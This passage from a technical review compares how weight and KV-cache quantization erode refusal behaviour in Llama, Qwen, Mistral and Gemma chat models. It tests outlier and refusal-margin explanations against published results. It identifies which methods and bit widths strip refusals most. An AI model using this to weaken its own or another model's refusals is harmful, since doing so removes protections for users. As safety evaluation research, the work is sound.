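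| 2 | Q2_K | Banterhearts, judge | | 3.7 (99.8) | | |

No row covers all four families, and only the NF4 row covers three. Only one figure is at 3 bits. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) complain that studies of compressed models typically compare full precision with a single quantized version, within a single family. They tested three models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at several levels of precision, but measured bias rather than refusal.

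### Llama and Qwen on medical requests

Twagirayezu and Mitra give the most useful comparison of Llama and Qwen, because they quantized both models with the same GPTQ settings and ran them in the same software. Qwen's refusal rate fell from 37.3% to 30.7%, a net loss of 30 refusals. Llama's rose by 5.6% of its baseline, which was between 37% and 75%, so the rise was between two and four points.

The gap between the two families is about nine to eleven points, with a standard error of just over four if the runs are treated as independent. This is reasonable evidence of a difference, but only if the keyword search is equally accurate for both models and both precisions. Twagirayezu and Mitra say Llama's gain may be a classifier error. If Llama's refusal rate didn't change, the gap is under seven points.

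Qwen lost this refusal while keeping nearly all of its accuracy. Its score on MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, went from 59.6% to 58.9%, and its score on a test for detecting false medical statements did not change. Llama's score on HealthBench, a set of open clinical conversations, fell from 49.4% to 38.0%, although it refused slightly more harmful requests than before. HealthBench is weaker evidence because each model graded its own replies. Even so, choosing between the two models by how well they kept their accuracy would have favored Qwen, which lost more refusal.

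Such rankings depend on the scale used. Meditron lost 28.3% of its refusals, which Twagirayezu and Mitra call the largest relative loss in the study, while Qwen lost 17.8%. But Meditron's refusal rate fell by only 2.9 percentage points. In log-odds, the two models are close, with falls of 0.37 for Meditron and 0.30 for Qwen.

### Llama and Mistral at 4 bits

Kharinaev and colleagues applied the same methods to Llama and Mistral, so their results can separate the effect of model family from the effect of method. QUIK rounds weights to evenly spaced values, as AWQ does, but leaves some of the most important parts of each matrix unquantized. AQLM, like QuIP#, is a vector method, meaning it quantizes several weights together.

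Neither Llama nor Mistral was consistently more robust at 4 bits. QUIK left Llama's share of safe replies unchanged and lowered Mistral's by 8.4 points, while AWQ and QuIP# both lowered Llama's more than Mistral's. If the runs are treated as independent, the gap under QUIK is more than four times its standard error, but the gaps under AWQ and QuIP#, about two and three points, are within sampling error. Only the QUIK result is therefore good evidence of a family difference, and the three results together make it unlikely that Mistral is more fragile than Llama under every 4-bit method.

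Results on XSafety are similar. Mistral lost 7.9 points under QUIK and Llama lost 0.5. Both models lost about one point or less under AWQ, while under QuIP# Llama lost 4.5 and Mistral 1.3. OpenSafetyMini is drawn from XSafety and the builds are the same, so this isn't an independent replication, but it shows that the gap under QUIK isn't limited to the harder questions.

Kharinaev and colleagues measured a loss of only 1.7 points in Mistral's safe replies under AWQ, whereas the judge's figures in Kadadekar's results implied that AWQ cut Mistral-7B's refusal rate by about 56 points. Part of this gap must come from the different measures, since a model can reply safely without refusing. The prompts and possibly the versions of Mistral also differed. Still, such a large gap is a reason not to treat the 56-point loss as typical of Mistral.

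### Llama and Mistral at 2 bits

Kharinaev and colleagues tested two methods of 2-bit quantization and found that both reduced safety more in Mistral than in Llama. QuIP# lowered Mistral's score by 14.7 points and Llama's by 8.8, while AQLM lowered them by 6.9 and 4.0.

Mistral's lower baseline can explain nearly all of the difference between Llama and Mistral. The log-odds of a safe reply fell by 0.92 in Llama and 0.87 in Mistral with QuIP#, and by 0.50 and 0.46 with AQLM.

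The gap remains after the same calculation at 4 bits under QUIK, where the log-odds fell by 0.55 in Mistral and rose slightly in Llama.

Llama in 2-bit AQLM gave safe replies to 89.0% of the OpenSafetyMini questions, compared with 84.8% for 16-bit Mistral. The worse 2-bit Llama build, made with QuIP#, scored within a percentage point of 16-bit Mistral. On this test, someone choosing between the two models would gain more from choosing Llama than from avoiding 2-bit weights.

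The judge rated 84.3% of the replies from Llama's 2-bit QuIP# build as safe, over five percentage points more than the human raters did, probably because it counted some incoherent replies as safe. The human raters did not assess Mistral, so both its safe replies and its extra unsafe ones could include incoherent replies.

SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test that asks models to pick the safe answer to a question, gave the opposite ranking. Quantizing with 2-bit QuIP# lowered Llama's accuracy by 19.2 points and Mistral's by 8.1, while AQLM lowered Llama's by 14.1 and Mistral's by 2.8. But the abliterated Llama scored 73.9% on SafetyBench, the same as the original, even though it gave far fewer safe replies to open questions. SafetyBench evidently measures whether a model can recognize a safe answer, not whether it will refuse, so its rankings shouldn't be used to compare refusal loss.

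Models quantized to fewer bits weren't always less safe either. Llama lost almost as much safety with QuIP# at 4 bits as at 2, and it was safer with 2-bit AQLM than with 4-bit QuIP#. A later version of the study, which Twagirayezu and Mitra describe as covering 66 quantized variants of four models, again found no method that was consistently best.

### Whether any family keeps its rank

Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to ranking consistently. It refused slightly more often after 4-bit GPTQ and NF4, while Qwen did not refuse more often after either. But the NF4 gap between them is only two prompts in a hundred, so the evidence for ranking Llama above Qwen comes almost entirely from one set of medical requests and a keyword search. Llama kept more safe replies than Mistral with QUIK and both 2-bit methods, but not with 4-bit AWQ or QuIP#.

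Whether Qwen2.5-7B or Mistral-7B loses more refusals depends on the quantization method and the refusal detector. Using phrase matching, Kadadekar found that Qwen lost slightly less refusal than Mistral under AWQ and more under GPTQ, but this detector missed most of Mistral's refusals. Under NF4, neither model had a net loss, although Mistral had more than twice as many changed labels as Qwen. Gemma can't be ranked at this size because the only comparison is between Gemma-7B and Llama 2. Llama 2's baseline attack success was so close to zero that the same shift in log-odds would produce very different losses in the two models.

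Families also differ when researchers quantize the KV cache instead of the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, the precision at which refusal began to collapse varied by four bits across families. However, a family that tolerates a low-precision cache may not tolerate low-precision weights.

The best-supported difference before quantization is that Llama-3.1-8B gives more safe replies than Mistral-7B-v0.2, especially to harder questions. Differences in how much refusal the models lose are smaller and depend more on the quantization method. The clearest is that QUIK damaged Mistral but barely affected Llama, while AWQ did little harm to either. How firmly each family learned to refuse can't easily explain this result alone, because both methods started from the same 16-bit models and therefore the same refusal margins. The rounding must have affected the two families'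 weights differently.

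## The explanation from outliers in weights and activations

QUIK lowered Mistral's rate of safe replies by 8.4 points but did not lower Llama's, so rounding must have affected the two models' weights differently. Outliers are the obvious candidate for the cause. The strongest version of the argument is that differences in training give each model family its own pattern of outliers, that these outliers determine how much error a given bit width introduces, and that the error damages refusal. If this is right, someone could predict how well a model's refusal will survive quantization by inspecting the 16-bit model, without sending it any harmful prompts.

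Good evidence shows that outliers increase rounding error, but the evidence that they explain refusal loss comes mostly from experiments that rounded the key-value cache instead of the weights.

### How one large weight coarsens its group

In a 3-bit group whose weights all lie between −0.1 and 0.1, the step between the eight available values is 0.2/7, or 0.029. If one weight is 0.8 instead, the range grows to 0.9 and the step to 0.129. Every other weight in the group is then rounded to −0.1, 0.03 or 0.16. The step is 4.5 times as large, so the variance of the rounding error is about 20 times as large.

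Even at 4 bits, the group with the outlier has a step of 0.06, about the same as the 0.067 step of a 2-bit group without one. In principle, a model with many groups like this could degrade as much at 4 bits as another model does at 2.

Quantization preserves the outlier itself, because the ends of the range are always among the available values. The other weights that share its scale lose precision, and the group size determines how many of them there are. One outlier affects 15 other weights in a Q2_K block of 16, but 4,095 if a single scale covers a whole row of 4,096.

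### How a large activation magnifies the error

Quantizing an ordinary weight can also cause an unusually large error in the output if that weight is multiplied by a large activation. A layer computes each output by multiplying weights by activations and adding up the results, so an error in a weight changes the output by that error times the activation. Suppose 100 weights have independent errors of about 0.01 and are multiplied by activations of about 1. Their combined effect on the output is typically about 0.1. One more weight with the same error, multiplied by an activation of 50, adds about 0.5, five times as much as the other hundred together.

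*DecDEC* (2024) shows that much of the rounding error in 3-bit and 4-bit AWQ builds of Llama-3-8B-Instruct comes from channels with large activations. A channel is one position in the activation vector, and each channel is multiplied by its own set of weights. On a sample of web text, correcting the error channel by channel reduced the total much faster when the channels with the largest activations were corrected first than when the order was random. AWQ already rescales the weights for channels with large activations to reduce this error, but much of it remains.

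The damage from quantization depends on the input text because activations do. *SPEAR* (2026) compared the activations of 16-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-2-7B on nine input sequences. The similarity between the two copies varied widely across inputs with round-to-nearest, GPTQ and AWQ. A quantized model could therefore be accurate on Wikipedia text and much less accurate on harmful requests, or the reverse.

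### Where outliers come from

*LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022) found that extreme activations in a few channels become more common as models grow, and that they appear throughout the network at around 6.7 billion parameters. If size were the only cause, larger models should be harder to quantize.

Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) replied in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale* that the outliers depend on how developers train a model, including their choice of weight decay and number format. Dettmers and Zettlemoyer's 3-bit results fit this explanation better, because the largest OPT and BLOOM models have almost the same number of parameters but only OPT failed. Differences in training could also plausibly explain why families differ, as could differences in tokens per parameter.

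A few tokens, often at the start of a text, produce activations far larger than any others, which researchers call massive activations. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the direction of these high-norm tokens is distinctive enough to serve as a model's signature. It also describes their effect on methods that round weights and activations to 8 bits. If one scale covers a whole matrix of activations, an extreme value makes the rounding step so large that many small activations round to zero. *PhaseQuant* (2026), which rounds activations to 4 bits, describes the common remedy of rotating the activations to spread a large value over many channels. If only the weights are rounded, massive activations keep their full precision and can do harm only through the weights they multiply.

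At the extreme, a model can depend on a single weight. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a specific weight of Llama-7B to zero left the model unable to produce sensible text. Rounding changes a weight much less than setting it to zero does, especially if the weight is at the end of its group's range.

These studies establish that outliers differ between models, but they don't rank Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma on a common scale.

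### The inputs that low-bit methods damage

If outliers in the 16-bit model cause the damage, different quantization methods should tend to fail on the same texts. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*. They quantized Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and Llama3-70B to 3 and 4 bits with AWQ, GPTQ, NormalFloat (the family of formats that includes NF4) and EfficientQAT, which retrains the model during quantization, and measured the added loss on individual passages of web text. Across 50 pairs of methods, the correlation between the errors averaged 0.82, so the methods usually did badly on the same passages.

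The size of the residual stream activations in the 16-bit model also gave some indication of which passages would have large errors after quantization. Chang and colleagues propose that this size affects how errors grow from layer to layer. On passages with large errors, the model depended on precise activations in its late layers. The outputs of the feed-forward gates, which control how much of each signal passes through, were especially important for keeping perplexity low.

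This high correlation is probably the best evidence that the vulnerability depends more on the model and the text than on the method. But it only means that the methods rank passages similarly, and one method can still do far more damage overall than another. The study also measured likelihood on web text, not refusal.

### Quantizing the key-value cache

*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, by Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, connects outliers to refusal. The researchers left all weights at 16 bits and rounded only the keys and values, the two vectors that each layer stores for every token so that later tokens can refer back to it. In the main runs, the rounding used a separate scale and offset for each token in each layer. They tested 11 chat models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, limited replies to 256 tokens, and used WildGuard to identify refusals.

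The table gives their results for the four families on the 520 AdvBench requests. Cache error is the mean squared difference between the original and rounded keys and values.

| Model | Cache error at 4 bits | Perplexity, 16 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Refusal, 16 bits (%) | 4 bits (%) | 3 bits (%) | 2 bits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.142 | 6.43 | 7.18 | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
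| Gemma-2-9B | 0.103 | 7.73 | 7.85 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.083 | 5.22 | 5.37 | 63.1 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.074 | 10.02 | 10.25 | 98.1 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.579 | 6.52 | 44,985 | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.132 | 3.71 | 4.09 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that collapse begins at 6 bits in Qwen2.5-7B, at 4 in Mistral-7B and at 2 in Llama and Gemma. The threshold for Mistral depends on the measure used. Their main measure is the share of original refusals that turn into compliance, which was 15.2% (50 prompts) for Mistral at 4 bits. But Mistral also refused 44 prompts it had previously answered, so its overall refusal rate fell by only 1.2 points, and at 3 bits the rate rose slightly. The 50 newly answered prompts still matter, but Mistral's overall refusal rate did not fall much until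 2 bits, as with Llama and Gemma.

Qwen2.5-7B is the exception. On a set of 19 blunt harmful requests, it lost five of its 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. It also lost 30 of 99 refusals in vLLM, a program companies use to serve models, when the cache was in one common 8-bit floating-point format.

It is less clear how much of Qwen's loss of refusal was harmful compliance. A perplexity of 44,985 means that the model could barely predict ordinary text. At 4 bits, WildGuard classified its replies as refusals for 97.2% of XSTest's safe prompts but only 10.0% of the harmful AdvBench requests. No working model would behave that way, which suggests that WildGuard was labelling broken text. However, two people read 200 replies from four models, counted garbled text as refusal, and agreed with WildGuard on 94% of them. Only some of those replies came from 4-bit Qwen, so the check doesn't establish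 how accurate WildGuard was on that model.

### Larger models with a quantized cache

In the same study, larger models kept more of their refusals than smaller ones in three model families. Qwen2.5-72B kept its refusals at 4 and 3 bits, while the 7B model lost most of them. At 3 bits, Yi-1.5-34B's refusal rate went from 94.8% to 94.4%, while Yi-1.5-9B's fell from 91.9% to 74.6%. At 4 bits, Mistral-Small-24B lost none of its original refusals, while Mistral-7B lost 15.2%.

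At 2 bits, the larger models lost their advantage. Qwen2.5-72B lost 97 points and the 7B model lost 79, while the larger Yi lost 82 and the smaller lost 75. Size made little difference between the Mistral models, as Mistral-7B lost 45 points and Mistral-Small lost 49 in one run and 40 in another. Accuracy followed the same pattern in Qwen3 models with GPTQ weights, where size helped a lot at 3 bits and hardly at all at 2.

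The comparisons have some weaknesses. Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small come from different generations and had very different baselines. The paper is also inconsistent about the 72B run, describing one scale per channel there but one per token in its methods section. If the 72B run used per-channel scales, which do less damage, part of the gap between the Qwen models comes from the method. In a separate run with a scale for each key channel, the 7B Qwen model still refused 85.8% of the requests at 4 bits.

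### What a separate scale for each channel repairs

To locate the damage, Xu and colleagues rounded one layer at a time to 3 bits and left the others at 16. They used a single scale for the whole layer, which is the harshest option. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer removed 82.9% of the refusals on AdvBench. The last layer had the next largest effect, at 56.3%. In Mistral-7B, no single layer removed more than 22.3%, but 11 of the 32 each removed more than 10%. Because the damage in Qwen was concentrated in a few layers, a simple repair worked. With its first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at 4, the model lost 1.9% of its refusals instead of 90.3%.

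They then took the most sensitive layer of each model and gave every channel its own scale, so that an outlier could no longer coarsen the rounding of other channels. The effect should depend on where the information behind refusal lies. Rounding variance grows with the square of the range, so for the channels that refusal depends on, separate scales remove this share of the squared error:

1 − (mean of R_c²) / R²,

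where R_c is the range of each such channel and R is the range of the widest channel in the layer. If the refusal channels have a tenth of the widest range, separate scales remove 99% of their error. If they have nine-tenths of it, separate scales remove only 19%, because these channels are themselves outliers and had fine enough rounding for their size already.

The middle columns below show the share of refusals lost on the researchers' own set of 63 prompts. The last two columns show how much of the loss on each set the separate scales removed.

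| Model | Lost, one scale (%) | Lost, separate scales (%) | Reduction, own prompts (%) | Reduction, AdvBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.8 | 31.2 | 54.5 | 74.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.2 | 7.9 | 76.9 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 5.9 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Separate scales removed at least half the loss in every family, which is strong evidence that outliers cause much of the damage. Xu and colleagues also argue that families differ in whether refusal shares channels with the outliers. They classify Qwen as having some overlap because separate scales reduced its loss by only 54.5%. But on AdvBench the reduction was larger for Qwen than for Mistral or Llama. Gemma's 100% reduction is based on only three refusals in one set and one in the other.

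A further experiment on Qwen's first layer supports the idea of an overlap more directly. Rounding only the 5% of channels with the largest activations removed 31.2% of the refusals, while rounding a random 5% removed 6.2%. In Mistral's most sensitive layer, each removed 5.3%. Qwen therefore seems to depend on its outlier channels, though perhaps for all its behavior and not just refusal.

The researchers also compared the error in these layers with each model's refusal direction. The component along that direction was 8.2 times as large in Qwen as in Mistral. Most of this difference comes from the total error, which was 4.5 times as large in Qwen, while the share of the error along the refusal direction was less than twice as large. The researchers took the direction from the residual stream and the error from the keys and values, which are shorter vectors in these models, and they don't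 explain how they matched vectors of different lengths.

### The average error is a poor guide

Mistral-7B had less cache error at 4 bits than Llama or Gemma, but more of its refusals turned into compliance. Total rounding error therefore can't explain how the families rank in refusal loss, even when the cache is quantized.

KIVI, a published cache method that gives each key channel its own scale and rounds values in groups of 32, shows even more clearly that refusal can recover without a lower average error. At 4 bits, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rate from 10.0% to 85.8%, although the average cache error grew from 0.59 to 0.78. At 2 bits, it left Llama's and Mistral's average errors almost unchanged, but both models refused far more often. Moving error away from the channels that matter for refusal was more effective at restoring it than reducing the average error.

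KIVI also tests the prediction that methods designed for outliers should narrow the gaps between families. At 4 bits, it cut the gap between Llama and Qwen from 84 points to under eight, but at 2 bits it widened the differences. Under the simpler method, refusal rates had collapsed to between 8% and 41% in all four models. With KIVI, Gemma refused 96.1% of the requests, Llama 80.4%, Mistral 42.5% and Qwen 37.7%. Large differences between families therefore remain after the worst of the outlier damage is removed, and outliers alone may not explain them.

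### Why the ranking may not apply to weights

Cache quantization rounds activations, so an extreme key directly sets the quantization step. Weight quantization leaves the keys at 16 bits, but it rounds the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights and which cache quantization doesn't change.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B show that the ranking of models under cache quantization doesn't carry over to weight quantization. The model lost 89 points of refusal on AdvBench with a 4-bit cache, but only 0 to 19 points with 4-bit weights in the experiments described earlier. Its cache results are therefore a poor reason to avoid Qwen when choosing a model for weight quantization.

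### Gemma, Llama and Qwen with protected weights

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) compared quantized models from three families, Gemma-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It tested two 4-bit methods that quantize weights and three 8-bit methods that also quantize activations.

Gemma produced invalid or irrelevant text when quantized with SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method that moves some of the difficulty of rounding large activations into the weights. The classifiers counted this text as successful attacks, so measured attack success on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, rose from 5.4% to 100%. The rise would otherwise suggest the largest difference between model families in any quantization experiment so far, but Al Hakim and colleagues left this version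 of Gemma out of their later analysis.

They attribute the failure to activation spikes, citing earlier work which found that models with gated feed-forward layers are prone to them, but they didn't measure spikes in Gemma themselves. Llama and Qwen also have gated layers, and SmoothQuant changed attack success against them by less than half a point on the same test, so gating can't be the whole reason. Unusually severe outliers in Gemma remain a plausible explanation.

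The differences between model families were small with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. The table shows attack success on Do-Not-Answer and on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful instructions.

| Model | Do-Not-Answer, 16 bits (%) | GPTQ (%) | AWQ (%) | HEx-PHI, 16 bits (%) | GPTQ (%) | AWQ (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 5.4 | 8.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.1 | 6.7 | 6.0 | 9.7 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
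| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.2 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 12.7 | 15.0 | 14.0 |

The baselines are close together, so this is one of the cleaner comparisons between families. Gemma lost the most on Do-Not-Answer but improved slightly on HEx-PHI, where Qwen lost the most. Quantizing Gemma to 8 bits with rounded activations ruined it, but quantizing it to 4 bits with only the weights rounded did little harm. This is good evidence that activation outliers matter much more when a method rounds the activations.

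The families differed more in other languages. On MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated into several languages, GPTQ lowered Llama's share of safe replies in Arabic from 31.9% to 15.3% and Qwen's from 81.4% to 72.3%, while Gemma's fell by just over a percentage point. In English, Llama's share fell by 4.6 points and the other two changed by about half a point or less. The judge classified nonsensical replies separately, so some of the drop in safe replies may be due to incoherence. The quantized Llama's SafetyBench score also fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, so quantization may have damaged the model more generally.

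Al Hakim and colleagues then tried to protect the weights that safety depends on. They scored each weight by

score = I_safe − β · I_gen,

where I_safe is the average squared gradient of the loss on AdvBench examples, I_gen is the same quantity on ordinary instructions, and β was 1 in the main tests. A squared gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the weight. The researchers added a similar score for fairness, kept the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and quantized the rest to 4 with AWQ. Such a build averages about 11 bits per weight, so it is hardly a low-bit model, though they also tried keeping 40% and 20%.

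Compared with ordinary AWQ, protection lowered attack success on Do-Not-Answer from 8.0% to 6.6% in Gemma, from 6.0% to 4.3% in Llama and from 3.6% to 3.3% in Qwen. In Arabic, Llama's share of safe replies rose from 24.7% to 89.1%, but the original 16-bit Llama's share was only 31.9%. Keeping more of the original weights should bring a quantized model closer to the original, so the 57-point improvement over the original must have some other cause.

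The choice of weights to protect may not matter much, either. The researchers compared their score with the *Q-resafe* score, which did better on Do-Not-Answer and worse on HEx-PHI at every level of protection. Protecting randomly chosen weights would show how much of the benefit comes from quantizing fewer weights. Since the score measures sensitivity, not size, the protected weights need not be outliers.

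### Outliers and refusal loss in the same builds

None of the weight-quantization studies described so far measured both outliers and refusal loss in the same builds. Kadadekar came closest, by measuring the extra rounding error in the neurons that respond most to harmful prompts. This extra error was about the same in builds that had lost refusal as in builds that had not. With only 11 builds, this is weak evidence against the outlier explanation.

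Kharinaev and colleagues' comparison of Llama and Mistral also fits this explanation poorly. QUIK leaves unquantized the parts of each matrix it identifies as most important, so it should have protected Mistral, the more fragile family. Instead, of their three 4-bit methods, it produced the widest gap between the two families. QUIK may have protected the wrong parts of Mistral, but that would mean the outliers it looks for are not the ones refusal depends on.

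Rotation would allow a better test of whether outliers cause the differences between families. Rotating weights and activations so that the two rotations cancel shrinks the outliers without changing the 16-bit model's behaviour or refusal margins. If outliers are the cause, rotating each model before plain 3-bit rounding should bring the models' refusal losses closer together. Rotating the cache didn't help every model. At 2 bits, it made Qwen2.5-7B comply with more harmful requests.

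## The explanation from alignment training and refusal margins

Outliers affect how much rounding disturbs a model, and alignment training may determine how much disturbance its refusals can withstand. Training a model to refuse many harmful requests, including disguised ones, may make it favor refusal over compliance by a wide margin. A model trained on few such requests might refuse just as often on an easy test, but by a narrow margin. The same rounding error could then overturn many of the second model's refusals and hardly any of the first's.

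This view could explain why models of the same size, with similar perplexity after quantization, lose different amounts of refusal. It also fits the evidence that a refusal depends heavily on its first few tokens, since a small change in those tokens can be enough to prevent the refusal.

### When a rounding error flips a refusal

Let *m* be the refusal margin on one prompt, and let quantization change it by ε. A model that always picks its most likely token stops refusing if ε is below −*m*. If ε follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability of that is

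P(flip) = Φ(−m/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* uses the same model for a rounded cache, with *m* defined by a linear boundary between activations that lead to refusal and those that lead to compliance.

As an illustration, with invented margins and σ set to 1, a refusal with a margin of 4 flips about 0.003% of the time and one with a margin of 1 flips 16% of the time. If alignment training had left both margins half as wide, the figures would be 2.3% and 31%.

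Doubling σ has the same effect as halving every margin, so a count of flipped refusals can't distinguish narrow margins from large rounding errors. The outlier explanation is about σ and the alignment explanation is about *m*, and both could be right.

A model's baseline refusal rate is weak evidence of how wide its margins are. Suppose model A's margins have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and model B's have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. Both models refuse 99.9% of requests at 16 bits. If the margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and quantization adds normal noise with standard deviation σ, the refusal rate after quantization is Φ(μ/√(τ² + σ²)). With σ = 2, A still refuses 98.3% of requests, but B refuses only 91.0%.

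### What happens to margins at 4 and 3 bits

Quantization may also change margins systematically. Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026) studied this in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*. According to the summary in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), they propose that margins shrink roughly linearly,

m′ ≈ c·m + b,

with *c* usually below 1, and that this fit predicts how many decisions flip in sixteen language models.

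Shrinkage alone wouldn't turn a refusal into compliance in a model that always picks its most likely token, because half of a positive margin is still positive. But the offset *b* and the scatter around the line can more easily push a smaller margin below zero. Shrinkage matters more directly when a program samples tokens at random. If the choice is between one refusing and one complying token, shrinking the margin from 2 to 1 lowers the chance of refusing from 88% to 73%.

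*Sirius-Tiamat* repeated the analysis on a much smaller model, a 421-million-parameter encoder that chooses among fixed options. Its margins did not shrink much, with the slope *c* staying between 0.95 and 1.01, but the offset became more negative and the scatter grew as the bit width fell. The last column gives the probability that a flipped decision had a smaller original margin than one that didn't flip.

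| Bits | Offset | Scatter (standard deviation) | Decisions flipped (%) | Predicted (%) | Flipped had smaller margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.02 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| 6 | +0.04 | 0.43 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| 5 | −0.10 | 0.74 | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.97 |
| 4 | −0.43 | 1.30 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 0.91 |
| 3 | −1.23 | 2.47 | 15.3 | 13.7 | 0.78 |

The encoder's margins before quantization identify the vulnerable decisions almost perfectly at 8 bits but much less well at 3. If refusals in chat models behave similarly, the firmness of a model's refusals should be a better predictor of which ones survive at 4 bits than at 3. That assumption is very uncertain because this encoder doesn't write replies.

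The share of decisions with narrow margins also depends heavily on the questions. The encoder had a margin below 1 on 4% of its decisions for the kinds of question it was trained on, compared with 59% on public benchmarks in an unfamiliar format. A chat model could likewise have wide margins on direct harmful requests and narrow ones on jailbreaks.

A wide margin makes a flip unlikely but does not rule it out. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) tested another model that chooses among fixed answers. The original model was less than 70% confident on 16.3% of the questions, and these accounted for 90% of the flips in Q4_K_M and 86% in NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format. But the NVFP4 build also changed its answer on 11 of the 18,125 questions on which the original was at least 90% confident.

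### Real rounding flips more refusals than random noise

Razan and Shivam (2026) tested the idea on refusal. According to Kaya, they compared how real 4-bit rounding and isotropic noise (random noise with no preferred direction) added to the weights affected first-token margins. The refusals that broke were those with the smallest margins in the full-precision model, as the alignment explanation predicts. But the noise model predicted fewer flips than rounding caused, so rounding must affect refusal in some way that random noise doesn't.

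Rounding errors may line up with large activations, which magnify them. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) is compatible with this explanation. Across 802 compressed copies, it found that standard compression methods disturbed decision margins about as much as a generic change of the same size. That comparison matches changes by their effect on the model's output probabilities, so rounding could still disturb the output more than random weight noise does, without affecting any particular decision disproportionately.

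The simple model also uses the same σ for every prompt. Chang and colleagues found that different low-bit methods tend to do badly on the same passages of text, so σ probably varies between prompts. Using an average σ would then underestimate how many firm refusals flip on prompts where the error is unusually large.

Other evidence suggests that quantization can shift a model's overall tendency to refuse. On XSTest's harmless prompts, Abbas and colleagues found that NF4 lowered refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B and raised it in Qwen2.5-0.5B. All eight of their models refused fewer than half of these prompts at 16 bits. Errors with a mean of zero would usually push such a rate up towards 50%, because there are more answers to turn into refusals than refusals to turn into answers. The rate fell in the 1.5B model, so either most of its margins moved in the same direction, or its margins on these prompts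 were much narrower for refusals than for answers. If most margins moved together, their original widths would not have predicted the direction.

Kaya also cites Peng and colleagues (2024), who found that random changes to a model's weights leave its average safety intact as long as the weights stay within a "basin" around their original values. Wide margins would produce such a basin, since almost no refusals would be lost until the resulting errors approached the size of the margins.

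### Wider margins in larger models

If larger models have wider margins relative to their rounding errors, size should protect refusal too. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tests this on reward models, which score replies and help to train chat models. The margin here is the difference between two replies' scores, and a flip means the quantized model prefers the other reply. Most of the models tested belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose developers used one training recipe for all sizes, so differences in training are less of a problem than in most size comparisons.

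In the Qwen3-based models, NF4 quantization flipped 6.8% of decisions at 0.6B and 1.2% at 8B. From 0.6B to 8B, the standard deviation of the error fell from 0.34 to 0.10 of the spread of the margins, and the share of decisions within two standard deviations of a tie fell from 24.9% to 7.0%. This is good evidence that larger models trained in the same way can have more decisions with margins too large for 4-bit rounding error to flip.

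It is less clear whether the same is true of refusal. A larger reward model is better at distinguishing good replies from bad ones, so it makes sense that it scores them further apart. A larger chat model doesn't necessarily refuse by a wider margin, especially if its developer trained it to refuse less often.

The normal-noise model worked better for reward models than for chat models. It predicted more flips than occurred in all 30 reward-model tests. When Shewale and colleagues used chat models as judges, it predicted too few flips in two of six cases. The largest shortfall was for Qwen2.5-3B with round-to-nearest quantization, where it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would flip and 37.6% did. Some of the chat judges' decisions flipped despite margins three to five times the standard deviation of the error, which should almost never happen under normal noise. This resembles Razan and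 Shivam's result for refusal and is another reason to treat the illustrative percentages as an aid to intuition rather than a forecast.

Among the judges, Mistral-7B made 55% of its decisions within two standard deviations of a tie, compared with 33% for Qwen2.5-7B. It flipped slightly more of its decisions, 8.0% compared with 6.4%. Models of similar size can therefore differ in how vulnerable their decisions are to flipping, at least when judging replies.

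### Bias flips in 50 quantized models

The largest study of individual flips concerns social bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) tested 50 quantized builds of ten chat models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Ministral 8B, Qwen2 7B, and five sizes of Qwen2.5 from 0.5B to 14B. Each model had one 8-bit build, which used round-to-nearest, and four 4-bit builds, which used round-to-nearest, GPTQ, AWQ, and SmoothQuant followed by round-to-nearest.

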